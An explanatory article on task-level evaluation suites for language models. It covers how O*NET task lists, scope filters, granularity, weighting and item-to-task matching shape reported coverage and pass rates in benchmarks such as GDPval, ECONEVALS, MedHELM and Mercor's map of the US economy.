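# Task-level capability evaluation suites for language models across domains

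## What task-level evaluation suites measure

A task-level evaluation suite tests a language model on the separate tasks that make up a domain of work, which may be a single occupation, a profession or a whole economy. The suite's builders list the tasks in the domain, write test cases for each, give the cases to the model, and report which tasks it does well enough.

O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, lists 22 tasks for lawyers, which West Virginia University's *Example Career* reproduces in full. Lawyers draft wills and contracts, study statutes, search public records and estimate how cases are likely to end. They also negotiate settlements, supervise legal assistants, select jurors and act as trustees or guardians. A task-level evaluation suite for lawyers would measure which of the 22 tasks a given model can do.

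An overall benchmark score does not show which tasks a model can do well. Suppose a test has the same number of cases for each of 22 tasks, and two models both get half the cases right. The first model gets half right on every task, while the second gets everything right on 11 tasks and nothing right on the other 11. A law firm could hand 11 tasks to the second model and perhaps none to the first.

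Real benchmarks also leave much of the list untested. OpenAI released five test cases for each of 44 occupations, including lawyers, from its benchmark *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). Professionals judged 47.6% of the outputs from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, the best model at the time, to be as good as a human expert's or better. That figure is an average across all 44 occupations, and five cases are too few to assess 22 tasks well.

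### The O\*NET hierarchy

O\*NET describes work at several levels. The broadest are the generalized work activities, such as "Documenting/Recording Information". O\*NET's *GWAs to IWAs* lists 332 intermediate work activities below these, and there are 2,087 detailed work activities at the next level down. O\*NET's *GWAs to IWAs to DWAs* places each detailed activity under exactly one intermediate activity, and each intermediate activity under exactly one generalized activity. Tasks are the narrowest level, and each belongs to only one occupation, whereas a detailed work activity groups similar tasks from different occupations.

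The lawyer's task of preparing, drafting and reviewing legal documents shows how the levels connect. It falls under the detailed work activity "Prepare legal documents", which O\*NET's *Occupation keyword search* lists for lawyers. Singulariki's *Prepare legal documents*, a page on an unofficial site that uses O\*NET data, groups 20 tasks from 10 occupations under this activity. It places the activity under the intermediate activity "Prepare legal or regulatory documents", which it places under "Documenting/Recording Information". A test result for "Prepare legal documents" therefore combines the lawyer's drafting with related work from other occupations, so a model could score well overall even if it did badly on wills.

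The link between tasks and detailed activities is looser than the links higher up, because one task can belong to several activities. O\*NET's *Tasks to DWAs* records 24,087 links for fewer than 19,000 tasks. Adding up results by activity therefore counts some tasks more than once.

*Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (Wan, Hatgis-Kessell et al., 2026) describes the US economy with O\*NET's 1,016 occupations, 2,087 detailed work activities and 18,796 tasks. Other studies count 923 occupations, which is the number of titles O\*NET classes as "data-level". The other 93 are military titles and residual "All Other" categories. Percentages therefore depend on which total is used. The paper describes a set of 857 occupations as 93% of the total, which is correct for 923 titles, but the same set is 84% of all 1,016.

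The number of tasks also changes between releases. O\*NET's *Task Statements* file had 18,797 rows in release 30.0, 18,796 in release 30.1 and 18,838 in release 31.0. For release 31.0, O\*NET also added or updated detailed work activities and their links for 205 occupations. Two suites described as following O\*NET may therefore have slightly different underlying lists.

### From a test item to a share of tasks passed

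A test item is one concrete case of a task, with its instructions and files. In GDPval, an item consists of a request, often with reference files, and a deliverable, which is the work product requested. For the lawyer's drafting task, an item might contain a client's wishes, a list of assets and a request for a finished will. Confusingly, many benchmark builders call each item a "task". GDPval's 1,320 "tasks" are test items. The experts who wrote them then matched them to O\*NET's tasks.

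The success criterion is the rule that decides whether an output passes, and the pass rate is the share of outputs that meet it. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), a survey from MIT, asked people with experience of the job to rate model outputs from 1 to 9 according to how a manager would view them. Its baseline threshold for passing was a rating of 7 or more, which meant that the output was usable without further edits.

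Test coverage is the share of a domain's tasks for which the suite has enough items. The builder decides how many are enough. In *A benchmark map of the US economy*, Mercor, a company that supplies expert-made data to AI developers, requires at least five items per task.

The last basic measure is the share of tasks passed, meaning the share of tasks on which a model's pass rate reaches a stated level. Suppose a legal suite has ten items for each of 15 tasks and none for the other seven, so its test coverage is 15 out of 22, or 68%. A model produces one output for each item, and a practising lawyer passes those that could go to the client unedited. Eight of the ten outputs on the drafting task pass, so the model's pass rate on that task is 80%. If the suite's builders have set the level at 80%, the model passes the task.

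Suppose the model reaches that level on nine tasks. It has then passed 60% of the 15 tested tasks, or 41% of all 22. The 41% figure counts the seven untested tasks as failures, while the 60% figure leaves them out and so describes only part of the lawyer's job. Either figure is defensible as long as the builders say which one they used.

### Four quantities that readers often confuse

Headlines about how much of a job "AI can do" draw on four different quantities. The lawyer's drafting task helps to keep them apart.

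| Quantity | Question about the drafting task | Evidence | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a suite tests | Does the suite have enough drafting items? | A count of items | Test coverage |
| What a model passes | How many of the model's drafts meet the criterion? | Scored outputs | Pass rate, share of tasks passed |
| What AI might help with | How far could AI speed up or perform the drafting? | An estimate, usually without a scored output | Exposure |
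| What people use AI for | How often do people ask an AI system for such drafts? | Records of use | Observed usage |

Test coverage measures the share of tasks that benchmark builders have written tests for. Mercor took 29 benchmarks, had a language model match their items to O\*NET tasks, and found enough items for 924 of 18,797 tasks, about 5%. This figure does not show whether models can do the other 95%. Mercor left out benchmarks that leading models have already mastered and describes its list as a first, incomplete one, so all existing tests together cover more than 5%.

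High exposure also does not reliably lead to more tests. On Mercor's map, tests cover lawyers' exposed tasks heavily but hardly cover those of legal secretaries and court clerks, whose exposure is similar. Mercor found that test builders tend to start with the occupations that have the largest total wages.

Exposure and measured performance rest on different kinds of evidence. Economists usually estimate exposure by asking people or language models to judge, from a task's description, how much AI could help with it. In *Self-Building Benchmarks*, del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler (2025) object that the conclusions remain speculative without evidence on performance. The objection is partly fair, but exposure estimates have the practical advantage that they can cover every task on the list, including the thousands for which nobody has written a test.

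Observed usage can diverge from exposure in both directions. Wan and colleagues estimated that current models could save workers at least a quarter of their time on 7,159 tasks. For 5,681 of these (79.4%), they found little or no use of Claude in the records that Anthropic publishes. Of the 2,017 tasks that did show some use, 539 fell below the quarter-of-time threshold. These records cover only Claude, so they exclude work done with other companies' models.

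Usage is even weaker evidence of performance. A record that many people asked a model for contracts shows demand for contracts, but somebody has to read the contracts to find out whether they were any good.

### From datasets to occupations

Earlier benchmarks also contained many "tasks", but the word meant something different. According to del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler, GLUE (2018) and SuperGLUE (2019) tested models on sentiment analysis, question answering and textual entailment (whether one sentence follows from another). Leading models soon approached or passed human scores.

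MMLU (2020) extended the approach to multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, including law. BIG-bench (2022) collected more than 200 tasks from several hundred contributors, many of them puzzles or linguistic problems. Stanford researchers released HELM the same year. It scored models on accuracy and other qualities, such as bias and efficiency, across scenarios built mostly from existing datasets. In practice, a "task" in these collections was a dataset with a scoring rule. A model that does well on MMLU's law questions can pick the right answer to an exam question, but it may not be able to draft a will for a client with complicated family and property arrangements.

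GDPval shifted testing from answers to work products. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote its tasks, which take an expert seven hours on average. Other professionals then compared the model's outputs with human work without being told which was which. The win rate is how often these raters prefer the model's output, though the 47.6% for Claude Opus 4.1 also includes ties. The benchmark covers only self-contained work on a computer, so it does not measure performance in work such as a lawyer's negotiations or court appearances.

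del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler started from the O\*NET list itself and had a language model write an exam for each suitable task. They considered 2,058 core tasks in business, management and computing occupations. Only 149 of them, or 7%, could support a practical exam that a model could take in text alone, without tools.

Two projects in 2026 aimed to cover much more of the US task list, though neither has tested all of it. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* collected ratings on 12,078 instances of 6,648 tasks, about 35% of the list. It first used GPT-4 to discard tasks on which a language model would save less than 10% of the time, so its results describe the tasks where models looked more promising. Its average of fewer than two instances per task is enough to estimate how models do across thousands of tasks taken together, but far too few to show whether a model can do a particular task,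 such as drafting legal documents.

Wan and colleagues at Stanford took the opposite approach with their suite, ECONEVALS. They produced test queries for all 2,087 detailed work activities but published results for only 226 benchmarks, each with at least 50 queries. Allowing for overlaps, these benchmarks cover 163 detailed activities, about 8% of the total, and 43 whole occupations. The ten models they tested exclude the most expensive ones of the time, and all ten are now well behind the frontier. A language model scored each response by comparing it with one from an older model, o3-mini. This method ranks the models but does not establish that a draft is fit to send to a client, since a draft can be better than o3-mini's and still be unusable.

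### The steps of building a suite

The order of decisions in building a suite matters because they depend on one another. A builder who splits legal drafting into wills, deeds and contracts needs three sets of test items instead of one, and a builder who chooses a success criterion after seeing the outputs can adjust it to fit them.

1. List the tasks of the domain and set the scope, for example by deciding whether a lawyer's court appearances stay in.
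2. Choose the granularity, which is how finely to divide the domain into tasks.
3. Write test items for each task, and have practitioners check that they resemble real work.
4. Fix the success criterion, along with the pass rate a model must reach for a task to count as passed.
5. Choose the raters, who may be human professionals or an LLM judge (a language model that scores outputs in their place), and measure inter-rater agreement, which is how far different raters give the same output the same score.
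6. Run the models, calculate a pass rate for each task and estimate the share of tasks passed, with its margin of error.
7. Publish the results together with the test coverage, and keep any figures for exposure or observed usage separate from them.

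## Listing the tasks of a domain and setting the scope

A suite measures performance only on the tasks on its list, so its builders start by choosing that list. They usually take it from a government taxonomy, draw it up with practitioners, or derive it from the requests people already make of AI systems. They then narrow it to the work they intend to test. Both the choice of list and the narrowing change the percentage the suite reports.

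### Government taxonomies

O\*NET's main advantage is breadth. It describes roofing and cooking in the same form as programming, and includes much work that nobody would think of giving to a language model. Anyone who builds a suite from it has to remove the unsuitable tasks deliberately, and readers can count the tasks removed. Readers can also compare two suites task by task if both use the same release.

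However, the O\*NET list describes jobs in the United States. Its tasks for lawyers include selecting jurors and helping to develop federal and state programmes. German lawyers do not select jurors, and in England barristers and solicitors divide the work that O\*NET lists under one occupation. A suite for either country would need its own list.

O\*NET also updates its task ratings much less often than its other occupation data. According to O\*NET's *Occupation Update Summary*, an average of 848 occupations received an update each year between 2016 and 2025, but that count includes any change to an occupation's data, such as a new job title. O\*NET's *Appendix 4. Content Updates Since Release 4.0* lists new task ratings for only 78 to 100 occupations in each main annual release from 25.0 to 30.0. At that pace, updating the ratings for all 923 occupations would take nine to twelve years.

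O\*NET has also changed its rule for keeping a task on the list. Each task has a relevance rating, the percentage of surveyed workers who say that it is part of their job. In release 29.0, O\*NET raised the minimum rating from 10% to 25%, which affected the 80 occupations with new ratings and 466 task statements in 228 other occupations. A task that 15% of an occupation's workers perform could therefore disappear from the list even though the work had not changed.

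O\*NET also divides tasks into core and supplemental. *Lawyers*, a careers page that uses release 29.1, lists 15 core tasks and seven supplemental ones, with presenting cases to judges and juries among the supplemental. An older *Lawyers* page lists that task as core. A suite builder who keeps only core tasks, as del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler did, would therefore include or exclude it depending on the release.

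### Lists drawn up with practitioners

Practitioners can describe work that a general taxonomy treats too broadly or misses. Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2025) took the first task list for *MedHELM*, Stanford's medical suite, from a *JAMA* review of earlier tests of language models in health care. Together with one clinician, they organized it into 98 tasks, 21 subcategories and five categories. For example, the task of generating a differential diagnosis (a list of conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms) belongs to the subcategory "Supporting Diagnostic Decisions" within the category "Clinical Decision Support".

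The builders then surveyed 29 practising clinicians from 14 specialties. The clinicians assigned each of the 21 subcategories to one of the five categories, and 96.7% of their answers matched the builders' own. They also gave the list an average of 4.21 out of 5 for how fully it covered routine medical work, and left 107 comments. The builders used the comments to revise the list, which grew to 121 tasks in 22 subcategories.

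The 96.7% figure is weaker support than it looks because it measures agreement on where the headings belonged. A clinician can see that "Planning Treatments" is a kind of decision support without knowing whether the tasks under it are the right ones. The rating of 4.21 is more direct evidence of completeness, but it applies to the draft of 98 tasks, and people who read a ready-made list may not notice what is missing. The comments were probably the most useful part, since they led to 23 more tasks. A more demanding check would be to have clinicians keep a diary of their work for a week and then count how many entries matched a task on the list.

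Because the first draft of MedHELM's task list came from earlier tests of language models, its five categories cover decisions, notes, communication, research and administration, but leave out surgery and physical examinations. A model could therefore pass every task in MedHELM without being tested on all the tasks in medicine. The survey also did not ask how often clinicians perform each task, so the list offers no basis for giving common tasks more weight.

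### Categories built from usage

A company choosing a model for its own staff may care little about the wider economy. At Atlassian, a workplace software company, Wang, Yi and colleagues (2025) sorted the company's use cases into 14 tasks in *Enterprise Large Language Model Evaluation Benchmark*. Eight draw on data from Rovo, the company's chat assistant. In one, the model turns a plain-English request into the query language of Jira, Atlassian's project-tracking program. Occupational taxonomies are unlikely to list that task, but it matters a good deal to people who use Jira every day.

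Usage data are a poor guide to tasks that people have not yet tried giving to models. A list built from the Claude records that Wan and colleagues examined would leave out most of the tasks where they expected models to save substantial time. Patwardhan and colleagues similarly call adoption and usage figures lagging indicators, because electricity and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy.

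People also tend to stop asking a model for things it does badly, so a list of tasks drawn from their requests will favour the model. A log of requests records what people asked for, but not how much of their job those requests made up. A suite built this way can rank models for a company's existing uses, but it cannot be used to estimate the share of an occupation's tasks that a model can do.

### From the full list to a scope

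Patwardhan and colleagues narrowed the US economy to the 44 occupations in GDPval with three filters.

1. They kept sectors that contributed more than 5% of US GDP in the second quarter of 2024. Nine qualified, including manufacturing, health care and government. Agriculture and construction did not.
2. Within each sector they looked for the occupations with the highest total wages, meaning the number of workers multiplied by their average pay. This favours large occupations as well as well-paid ones. Three million people who earn $40,000 each outrank 500,000 people who earn $150,000.
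3. They required each occupation to be predominantly digital. GPT-4o labelled every O\*NET task in the occupation as digital or non-digital, and the occupation qualified if digital tasks made up at least 60% of the total after weighting.

Workers in GDPval's 44 occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year, but that sum includes pay for work that GDPval does not test. An occupation can qualify with up to 40% of its weighted tasks done away from a computer, and its whole wage bill still counts toward the total. GDPval also excludes work that involves communication between people, proprietary software, personally identifiable information or extensive tacit knowledge (know-how that workers find hard to write down).

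The MIT survey, *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, filtered tasks instead of occupations. It used GPT-4 to select tasks with an estimated time saving of at least 10%, which kept 11,768 of the 18,786 tasks in O\*NET 29.2 (62.6%). This threshold was deliberately low. An earlier exposure study by Eloundou and colleagues used 50%, which excludes many tasks that are only partly text. GPT-5 then wrote six cases for each remaining task and checked that a model could complete them in text with the information provided, which removed another 232 tasks and left 11,536.

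Workers had rated 6,648 of those tasks by July 2026. They picked tasks from a list for their own occupation, so the rated tasks are not a random sample of the 11,536 and depend partly on which workers joined the survey and which tasks they chose to assess. The GPT-4 filter also becomes outdated, because agents that operate software can now do some work that an older model may have classified as unsuitable.

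*JobBench* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) selected tasks based partly on what workers wanted to hand over to AI. It used WorkBank, a survey in which more than 1,500 workers rated, from 1 to 5, how much they would like an AI agent to take over each duty in their occupation. *JobBench* kept occupations with an average rating above 3, ranked them by total wages and selected 35. It then kept the duties that also scored above 3 and that an agent could carry out digitally and a grader could assess.

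The preference filter changes what a suite tests even within one occupation. Reporters in the survey most wanted help with checking facts against source material, and one JobBench task has the agent compare several years of water-quality data with official guidance. Li and colleagues contrast this with a GDPval item that requires an edited article based on a prepared packet of sources. They object that selecting by economic value treats AI as a replacement for workers. However, JobBench still used wages to choose among the eligible occupations. Its scores measure only how well agents do the work that people want to give away.

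*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, used O\*NET without ranking industries by size. GPT-4o mini screened all 1,016 O\*NET entries for work that requires expertise and produces digital outputs a grader can check objectively. After the builders merged variants of the same occupation, 117 occupation codes remained. They grouped these into 51 subdomains and added four for newer kinds of work missing from the official classification, for a total of 55.

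Requiring objective checking narrows the scope. Sun and colleagues reject "Design an RPG game with monsters" as a test item because there is no definite target to compare the result with. They accept a request to reproduce an existing game because a program can check the result. Much professional work is more like the rejected item. A lawyer's advice on whether to settle, for example, may be good or bad without there being a reference answer to compare it with.

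### The dispute over representative selection

In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) of SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, reject the economy-wide approach. They expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few sectors that can earn a high return on the most capable models. They therefore argue that building a general benchmark around shares of GDP or the O\*NET taxonomy is a mistake, and that anyone tracking frontier models should test them where they will have the greatest impact.

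GDPx covers eleven domains: chip design, cybersecurity, biology, finance, law, quantitative trading, hardware design, materials science, software engineering, alignment (making AI systems behave as intended) and recursive self-improvement (AI building better AI). It deliberately leaves out insurance, as well as government and real estate, which are both among GDPval's nine sectors.

Patwardhan and colleagues want to judge the economic relevance of AI before people adopt it widely, and this goal favors representative selection. It requires evidence from work where adoption has barely begun, which a suite limited to the most promising domains cannot supply. Such a suite would also miss unexpected successes elsewhere. If models turned out to be very good at processing insurance claims, for example, GDPx would not detect it.

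Kan and colleagues are right that an average across the economy can hide what matters to a particular buyer. A chip designer learns little from how well a model edits property listings. But their argument depends on a forecast about where revenue will arise, and the forecast could be wrong. GDPx assumes this forecast, so its results cannot test it. GDPx is better suited to comparing the strongest models in demanding technical work, while any claim about how much of the economy's work models can do requires a representative suite.

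GDPval only partly meets that need. It selects the largest digital occupations in the largest sectors, so its results represent those occupations better than they represent the whole economy. A fully representative suite would draw tasks at random from the whole list, with a known chance of selecting each one. The MIT survey comes closer in breadth, but workers' choices determined which tasks it covered.

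### Weighting the tasks

A plain count treats selecting jurors and drafting contracts as equal parts of a lawyer's job. Weights let a builder give more importance to the tasks that matter most in practice. O\*NET's *Task Ratings* supplies three ratings for tasks in 911 occupations: frequency, importance and relevance. Patwardhan and colleagues divide each rating by its maximum, which is 7 for frequency, 5 for importance and 100 for relevance, and then take the average:

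task score = (frequency ÷ 7 + importance ÷ 5 + relevance ÷ 100) ÷ 3

task weight = task score ÷ the sum of all task scores in the occupation

The task weights in each occupation add up to 100%. If a task is missing a rating, the builders use the average of that rating across the occupation's other tasks. They treat core and supplemental tasks alike.

The following example uses invented ratings for a legal occupation with only three tasks.

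| Task | Frequency | Importance | Relevance | Task score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Represent clients in court | 5.6 | 4.5 | 100 | (0.80 + 0.90 + 1.00) ÷ 3 = 0.90 | 45% |
| Draft legal documents | 2.8 | 4.0 | 60 | (0.40 + 0.80 + 0.60) ÷ 3 = 0.60 | 30% |
| Search public records | 2.1 | 3.0 | 60 | (0.30 + 0.60 + 0.60) ÷ 3 = 0.50 | 25% |

Drafting and searching are digital tasks, but court appearances are not. If the tasks count equally, two of the three (67%) are digital, and the occupation would clear GDPval's 60% threshold. If they are weighted, the digital share is 55%, and the occupation falls below the threshold.

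GDPval uses the weights only to select occupations, but a builder can also apply them to results. A model that passed both digital tasks in the example would score 67% by task count and 55% by weight.

These weights are not shares of working time. O\*NET's frequency scale runs from yearly or less to hourly or more, so the formula gives an hourly task a frequency component seven times that of a yearly one, although the hourly task occurs roughly 2,000 times as often. The formula also ignores how long a task takes, so a builder who wants to estimate hours of work needs data on duration as well.

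### How the scope sets the denominator

Each filter reduces the number of tasks used to calculate a suite's success rate. In the MIT survey, 60% of the outputs from all models were usable without edits. The paper also describes this as models completing "60% of tasks", meaning the tasks in its data. The table shows what share of the full O\*NET list a model would have passed if it passed 60% of the tasks left at each stage and none of the removed tasks.

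| Stage of the MIT survey | Tasks left | 60% of these, as a share of all 18,786 |
|---|---|---|
| Full O\*NET list | 18,786 | 60% |
| GPT-4 expects a time saving of at least 10% | 11,768 | 38% |
| GPT-5 can write enough valid cases | 11,536 | 37% |
| Workers have rated outputs | 6,648 | 21% |

The figures in the last column are minimums, since nobody tested the removed tasks and models could probably do some of them. The paper does not extend its findings to all human work.

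Filters can also distort comparisons between occupations. Among the survey's 22 job families, installation, maintenance and repair had the highest pass rate, at 69.0%, and legal work had the lowest, at 49.8%. The survey excluded purely physical work, so the repair figure covers only the tasks in those jobs that require a model to produce text. Far more of legal work can be done in writing, and the tasks that remain after filtering include some of the hardest. The difference in pass rates therefore does not show that models are better at repair work as a whole than at legal work.

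The lawyer's list shows how much the scope depends on the builder's judgement. Four of the 22 tasks centre on hearings and trials: representing clients in court or before government agencies, presenting cases to judges and juries, selecting jurors and arguing motions, and presenting evidence. Removing these and a fifth task, supervising legal assistants, leaves 17. Some other tasks are less clear. "Perform administrative and management functions" could mean preparing invoices or running an office, and probate work combines written advice with court procedure. Both remain on the list here, but another builder might reasonably remove them.

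The model in the earlier example passed nine tasks, or 60% of the 15 tested and 41% of all 22. If all nine are among the 17 still in scope, it has passed 53% of those. A stricter builder might also remove tasks that depend on dealing with people or holding a legal office: negotiating settlements, negotiating contracts, gathering evidence through interviews, conferring with colleagues, and acting as a trustee or guardian. That leaves 12 tasks, and a model that passes nine of them has passed 75%.

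The same nine passes can therefore produce a pass rate of 41%, 53%, 60% or 75%. To prevent confusion, builders should publish the full task list, give a reason for each task they removed, and report the pass rate for both the full list and their chosen scope.

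## Choosing how finely to divide tasks, and what this does to coverage

After settling a suite's scope, builders must choose its granularity, meaning how finely to divide the work. A suite for lawyers can treat drafting legal documents as one task, or it can list wills, leases and patent applications separately. Finer division requires more test items and usually lowers coverage. On Mercor's map of the US economy, the same set of items covers 5% of tasks but reaches 73% of job families.

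### The test coverage formula

Test coverage has a simple formula:

test coverage = tasks in scope with at least k matched test items ÷ all tasks in scope

Here k is the smallest number of items the builders accept as enough. Most benchmark items have no O\*NET label, so a person or a language model has to match each one to its tasks.

Coverage depends on which level of the taxonomy the builders count at, on k, and on how loosely they match items to tasks. The legal suite in the earlier example has ten items for each of 15 tasks, so its coverage is 15 out of 22, or 68%, for any k up to 10. At k = 11, the same 150 items give a coverage of zero.

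### GDPval at different levels

Patwardhan and colleagues compared GDPval's 220 public items with three O\*NET lists. The last row of this table compares their task count with the total number of tasks in O\*NET.

| O\*NET list | Entries on the list | Entries with at least one item | Test coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skills | 35 | 25 | 71.4% |
| Generalized work activities | 41 | 26 | 63.4% |
| Tasks in GDPval's 44 occupations | 1,470 | 208 | 14.15% |
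| All tasks | 18,796 | 208 | 1.1% |

O\*NET's skills are general abilities, such as reading comprehension and critical thinking, that nearly every office job uses. The 41 generalized work activities are almost as broad. A single test item on drafting a will could cover "Documenting/Recording Information" for the whole economy, but it covers only a few of the 22 tasks listed for lawyers.

Patwardhan and colleagues write that GDPval covers most work activities for its occupations. This is accurate for the 41 activities, but a reader who takes "work activities" to mean tasks would overestimate the public subset's coverage more than fourfold. The full set has six times as many items and probably covers more tasks.

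The 14.15% figure also depends on setting k = 1. Very few tasks would probably reach k = 5, because each occupation has only five public items and all five would have to involve the same task.

Matching has a smaller effect here. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 match the same 220 items to the same 41 activities, which they call skills. They report coverage of 58.5%, or 24 activities instead of 26.

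Their wider survey found that 43 benchmarks for AI agents together cover 85.4% of the activities but only 56.5% of work domains (13 of O\*NET's 23 job families). Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to activities being shared across occupations. A single benchmark item about one occupation may involve getting information, analysing data and coordinating with others, and so count towards three activities.

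Coverage at k = 1 also hides how unevenly the items are distributed, because the formula counts a family with a handful of items the same as one with thousands. In the same survey, management accounted for 1.4% of the benchmark examples and legal work for 0.3%, while computing and mathematics had far more than any other family.

### Splitting the lawyer's drafting task

O\*NET groups wills, deeds, patent applications, mortgages, leases and contracts under one drafting task. A lawyer who drafts wills every week may never have drafted a patent application, so a suite builder might well want to split them into separate tasks.

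Suppose the legal suite's ten drafting items are six wills, four leases and no patent applications. Splitting the drafting task into these three types lengthens the list from 22 tasks to 24. The table shows how this affects coverage, and how coverage changes if the builder splits every task into three and the existing items fall in the same 6–4–0 pattern.

| Task list | k = 1 | k = 5 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
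| Original 22 tasks | 15 of 22 (68%) | 15 of 22 (68%) | 15 of 22 (68%) |
| Drafting split into three | 16 of 24 (67%) | 15 of 24 (63%) | 14 of 24 (58%) |
| Every task split into three | 30 of 66 (45%) | 15 of 66 (23%) | 0 of 66 (0%) |

With the same 150 items, splitting a single task makes little difference to coverage, but splitting every task cuts it by a third at k = 1 and by two-thirds at k = 5. A high k therefore reduces coverage much more on a fine list than on a coarse one.

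Matching items to tasks too loosely can reverse the effect. If a language model labels every drafting item as relevant to wills, leases and patents, each of these three narrow tasks has ten items, and coverage rises to 17 of 24, or 71%. The suite would then appear to test patent drafting even though it contains no patent applications.

Dividing a task more finely changes what a reader learns about a model. If a model passes eight of ten legal drafting items, its overall pass rate is 80%. But if those items are six wills and four leases, and it passes all the wills and two of the leases, its pass rate is 100% on wills, 50% on leases and unknown on patents, which none of the items cover. A firm that mostly handles leases would be misled by the overall rate.

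### Mercor's map of the US economy

In October 2026, Mercor published the most detailed count so far of test coverage for the United States. Following the approach of Wang and colleagues, a language model tagged each item in 29 benchmarks with any number of O\*NET tasks. Mercor checked the tags against human experts' tags on its own APEX benchmarks, which are among the 29. Its headline figures use k = 5.

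| Level | Covered | Total | Test coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks with at least five items | 924 | 18,797 | 4.9% |
| Occupations with at least one such task | 208 | 923 | 22.5% |
| Job families with at least one such occupation | 16 | 22 | 72.7% |

(The 208 occupations here have nothing to do with the 208 tasks that GDPval covers.)

Coverage looks higher at the broader levels because a whole category counts as covered if even one of its tasks has a test. Five of the seven legal occupations count as covered, for example, but each may have tests for only one of its tasks. The count is 12 of 89 occupations for health-care practitioners and 9 of 62 for education and library work.

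Sun and colleagues also used broad categories and found similarly high coverage. They matched 16 earlier benchmarks to the 55 subdomains of *Agents' Last Exam* and found tests for 42 of them (76%) and none for the other 13. This is compatible with Mercor's 5%, since a subdomain may contain hundreds of tasks but needs only one match to count as covered.

#### Working hours instead of tasks

Mercor also estimates that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage. O\*NET does not record how long people spend on each task, so Mercor used estimates from *Estimating time spent on work tasks* (Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), which derives them in four steps.

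1. They convert O\*NET's frequency ratings into the number of times a day that a worker performs each task.
2. They have a language model compare pairs of tasks in the same occupation and decide which takes longer to do once.
3. They solve for durations that fit these rankings as well as the length of a working day.
4. They multiply each task's frequency by its duration to get its share of working time.

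The share of a job's tasks that a suite covers can differ widely from the share of working time it covers. Under an earlier method of estimating exposure, language models could help with 44% of a massage therapist's tasks, such as writing treatment plans and keeping records. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues estimate that these tasks take up only 16% of the therapist's working time. A suite that tested exactly these tasks would cover much less of the job by hours than by task count.

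On Mercor's map, by contrast, the 5% of tasks with enough items account for a larger share of working hours, roughly 10%. This is probably in part because benchmark builders favour occupations with large wage bills, which tend to employ many people.

Counting by hours also helps when builders disagree about how finely to divide tasks. Splitting drafting into three tasks raises its share of a plain count from 1 in 22 (5%) to 3 in 24 (13%), but its share of lawyers' working hours stays the same. However, the durations come from a language model's rankings, so Mercor's 90% is considerably less certain than its count of 924 tasks.

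#### Selection limits and commercial interest

Most of Mercor's choices lower coverage. The company leaves out benchmarks that leading models have mastered and includes only those that ask a model to do work, not answer questions about it. Benchmarks other than Mercor's own must also have at least 25 public items. Mercor capped the number of benchmarks in each job family, which mainly affects software engineering. It acknowledges that an incomplete list biases the estimate downwards by an amount that is hard to bound. The tagging raises coverage, since one item can count for any number of tasks.

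Mercor also has a commercial interest in the result. It connects professionals with AI laboratories, and its *Off-the-shelf data* offers expert-written task sets for AI developers to license, so Mercor benefits from large gaps in coverage. This does not make the count wrong, and other researchers can repeat most of it with a longer list of benchmarks. They cannot fully check APEX's contribution, because Mercor has kept some of the APEX prompts private.

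### Detailed work activities as a middle level

O\*NET's 2,087 detailed work activities are more specific than its 41 broad activities but less specific than its nearly 19,000 tasks. Wan and colleagues chose this level for ECONEVALS after trying the task level and finding it infeasible. Their method of matching real conversations to O\*NET made considerably more mistakes with tasks, and it found too few conversations for each task.

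This is probably because finer categories require more data. Wan and colleagues wanted at least 50 queries in each category, which requires about 104,000 matched queries for all the detailed activities but about 940,000 for all the tasks. They had about 4.5 million public chatbot conversations to search, but people's questions concentrate on a few kinds of work, and many are not about work.

Even at the middle level, real queries were enough for only 143 activities, or 6.9%. Wan and colleagues estimate that a more exhaustive search of these conversations, at about 300 times the cost, would have raised this to 806 activities, or 38.6%. Even then, the remaining 61% would need queries from elsewhere.

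Wan and colleagues also looked at the usage records that Anthropic publishes for Claude, which include a task if it has at least 15 conversations or five separate accounts. The records cover 17.2% of tasks but roughly half of detailed activities, because an activity counts as covered if any of its tasks is. These figures measure observed usage, but they depend on granularity just as test coverage does.

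The middle level combines different tasks into one score. Fifty queries meet the threshold for "Prepare legal documents" as a whole, but if most of them concern contracts, the score is weak evidence of how well a model prepares other legal documents.

### Matching items to tasks

Some items belong to several tasks. Wan and colleagues observe that GDPval's items resemble finished products, such as a legal brief, more than single tasks, such as legal research. To write a brief, a lawyer must study statutes, interpret them and draft a document, which are separate tasks in O\*NET. Patwardhan and colleagues report that most GDPval items involve more than one O\*NET task.

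A test item that matches three tasks, such as writing a legal brief, is realistic, but it provides weaker evidence about each task than the three matches suggest. If the brief fails, the grade alone does not show whether the model misread a statute or wrote badly. The item is also not equivalent to three independent tests.

Loose matching is a different problem, in which an item counts towards a task because the two share a subject, although the item does not require the model to do the task. In *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation*, Hudson (2026) matched 452 public benchmarks to O\*NET's 41 activities to help a bank compare models, making 1,750 assignments, or nearly four per benchmark.

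Hudson counts MMLU and a test of machine translation towards "Assisting and Caring for Others". MMLU has medical questions among its 57 subjects, which may explain the match, but answering multiple-choice questions about disease doesn't test whether a model can care for a patient. Because Hudson assigns whole benchmarks, MMLU's law and mathematics questions also count towards caring, and a model's MMLU score affects its rating on every activity to which Hudson assigns the benchmark.

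Hudson presents the mapping as a candidate for others to check. It is generous in places, but it leaves 17 of the 41 activities without any benchmark, most of them physical or managerial. Wang and colleagues found coverage of 35 activities with fewer than a tenth as many benchmarks, partly because their collection includes tests of social interaction and physical settings. They also matched individual items and interpreted activities broadly enough that digital work counted towards some that sound physical. A longer list of benchmarks does not necessarily cover more activities if the matching rule is stricter.

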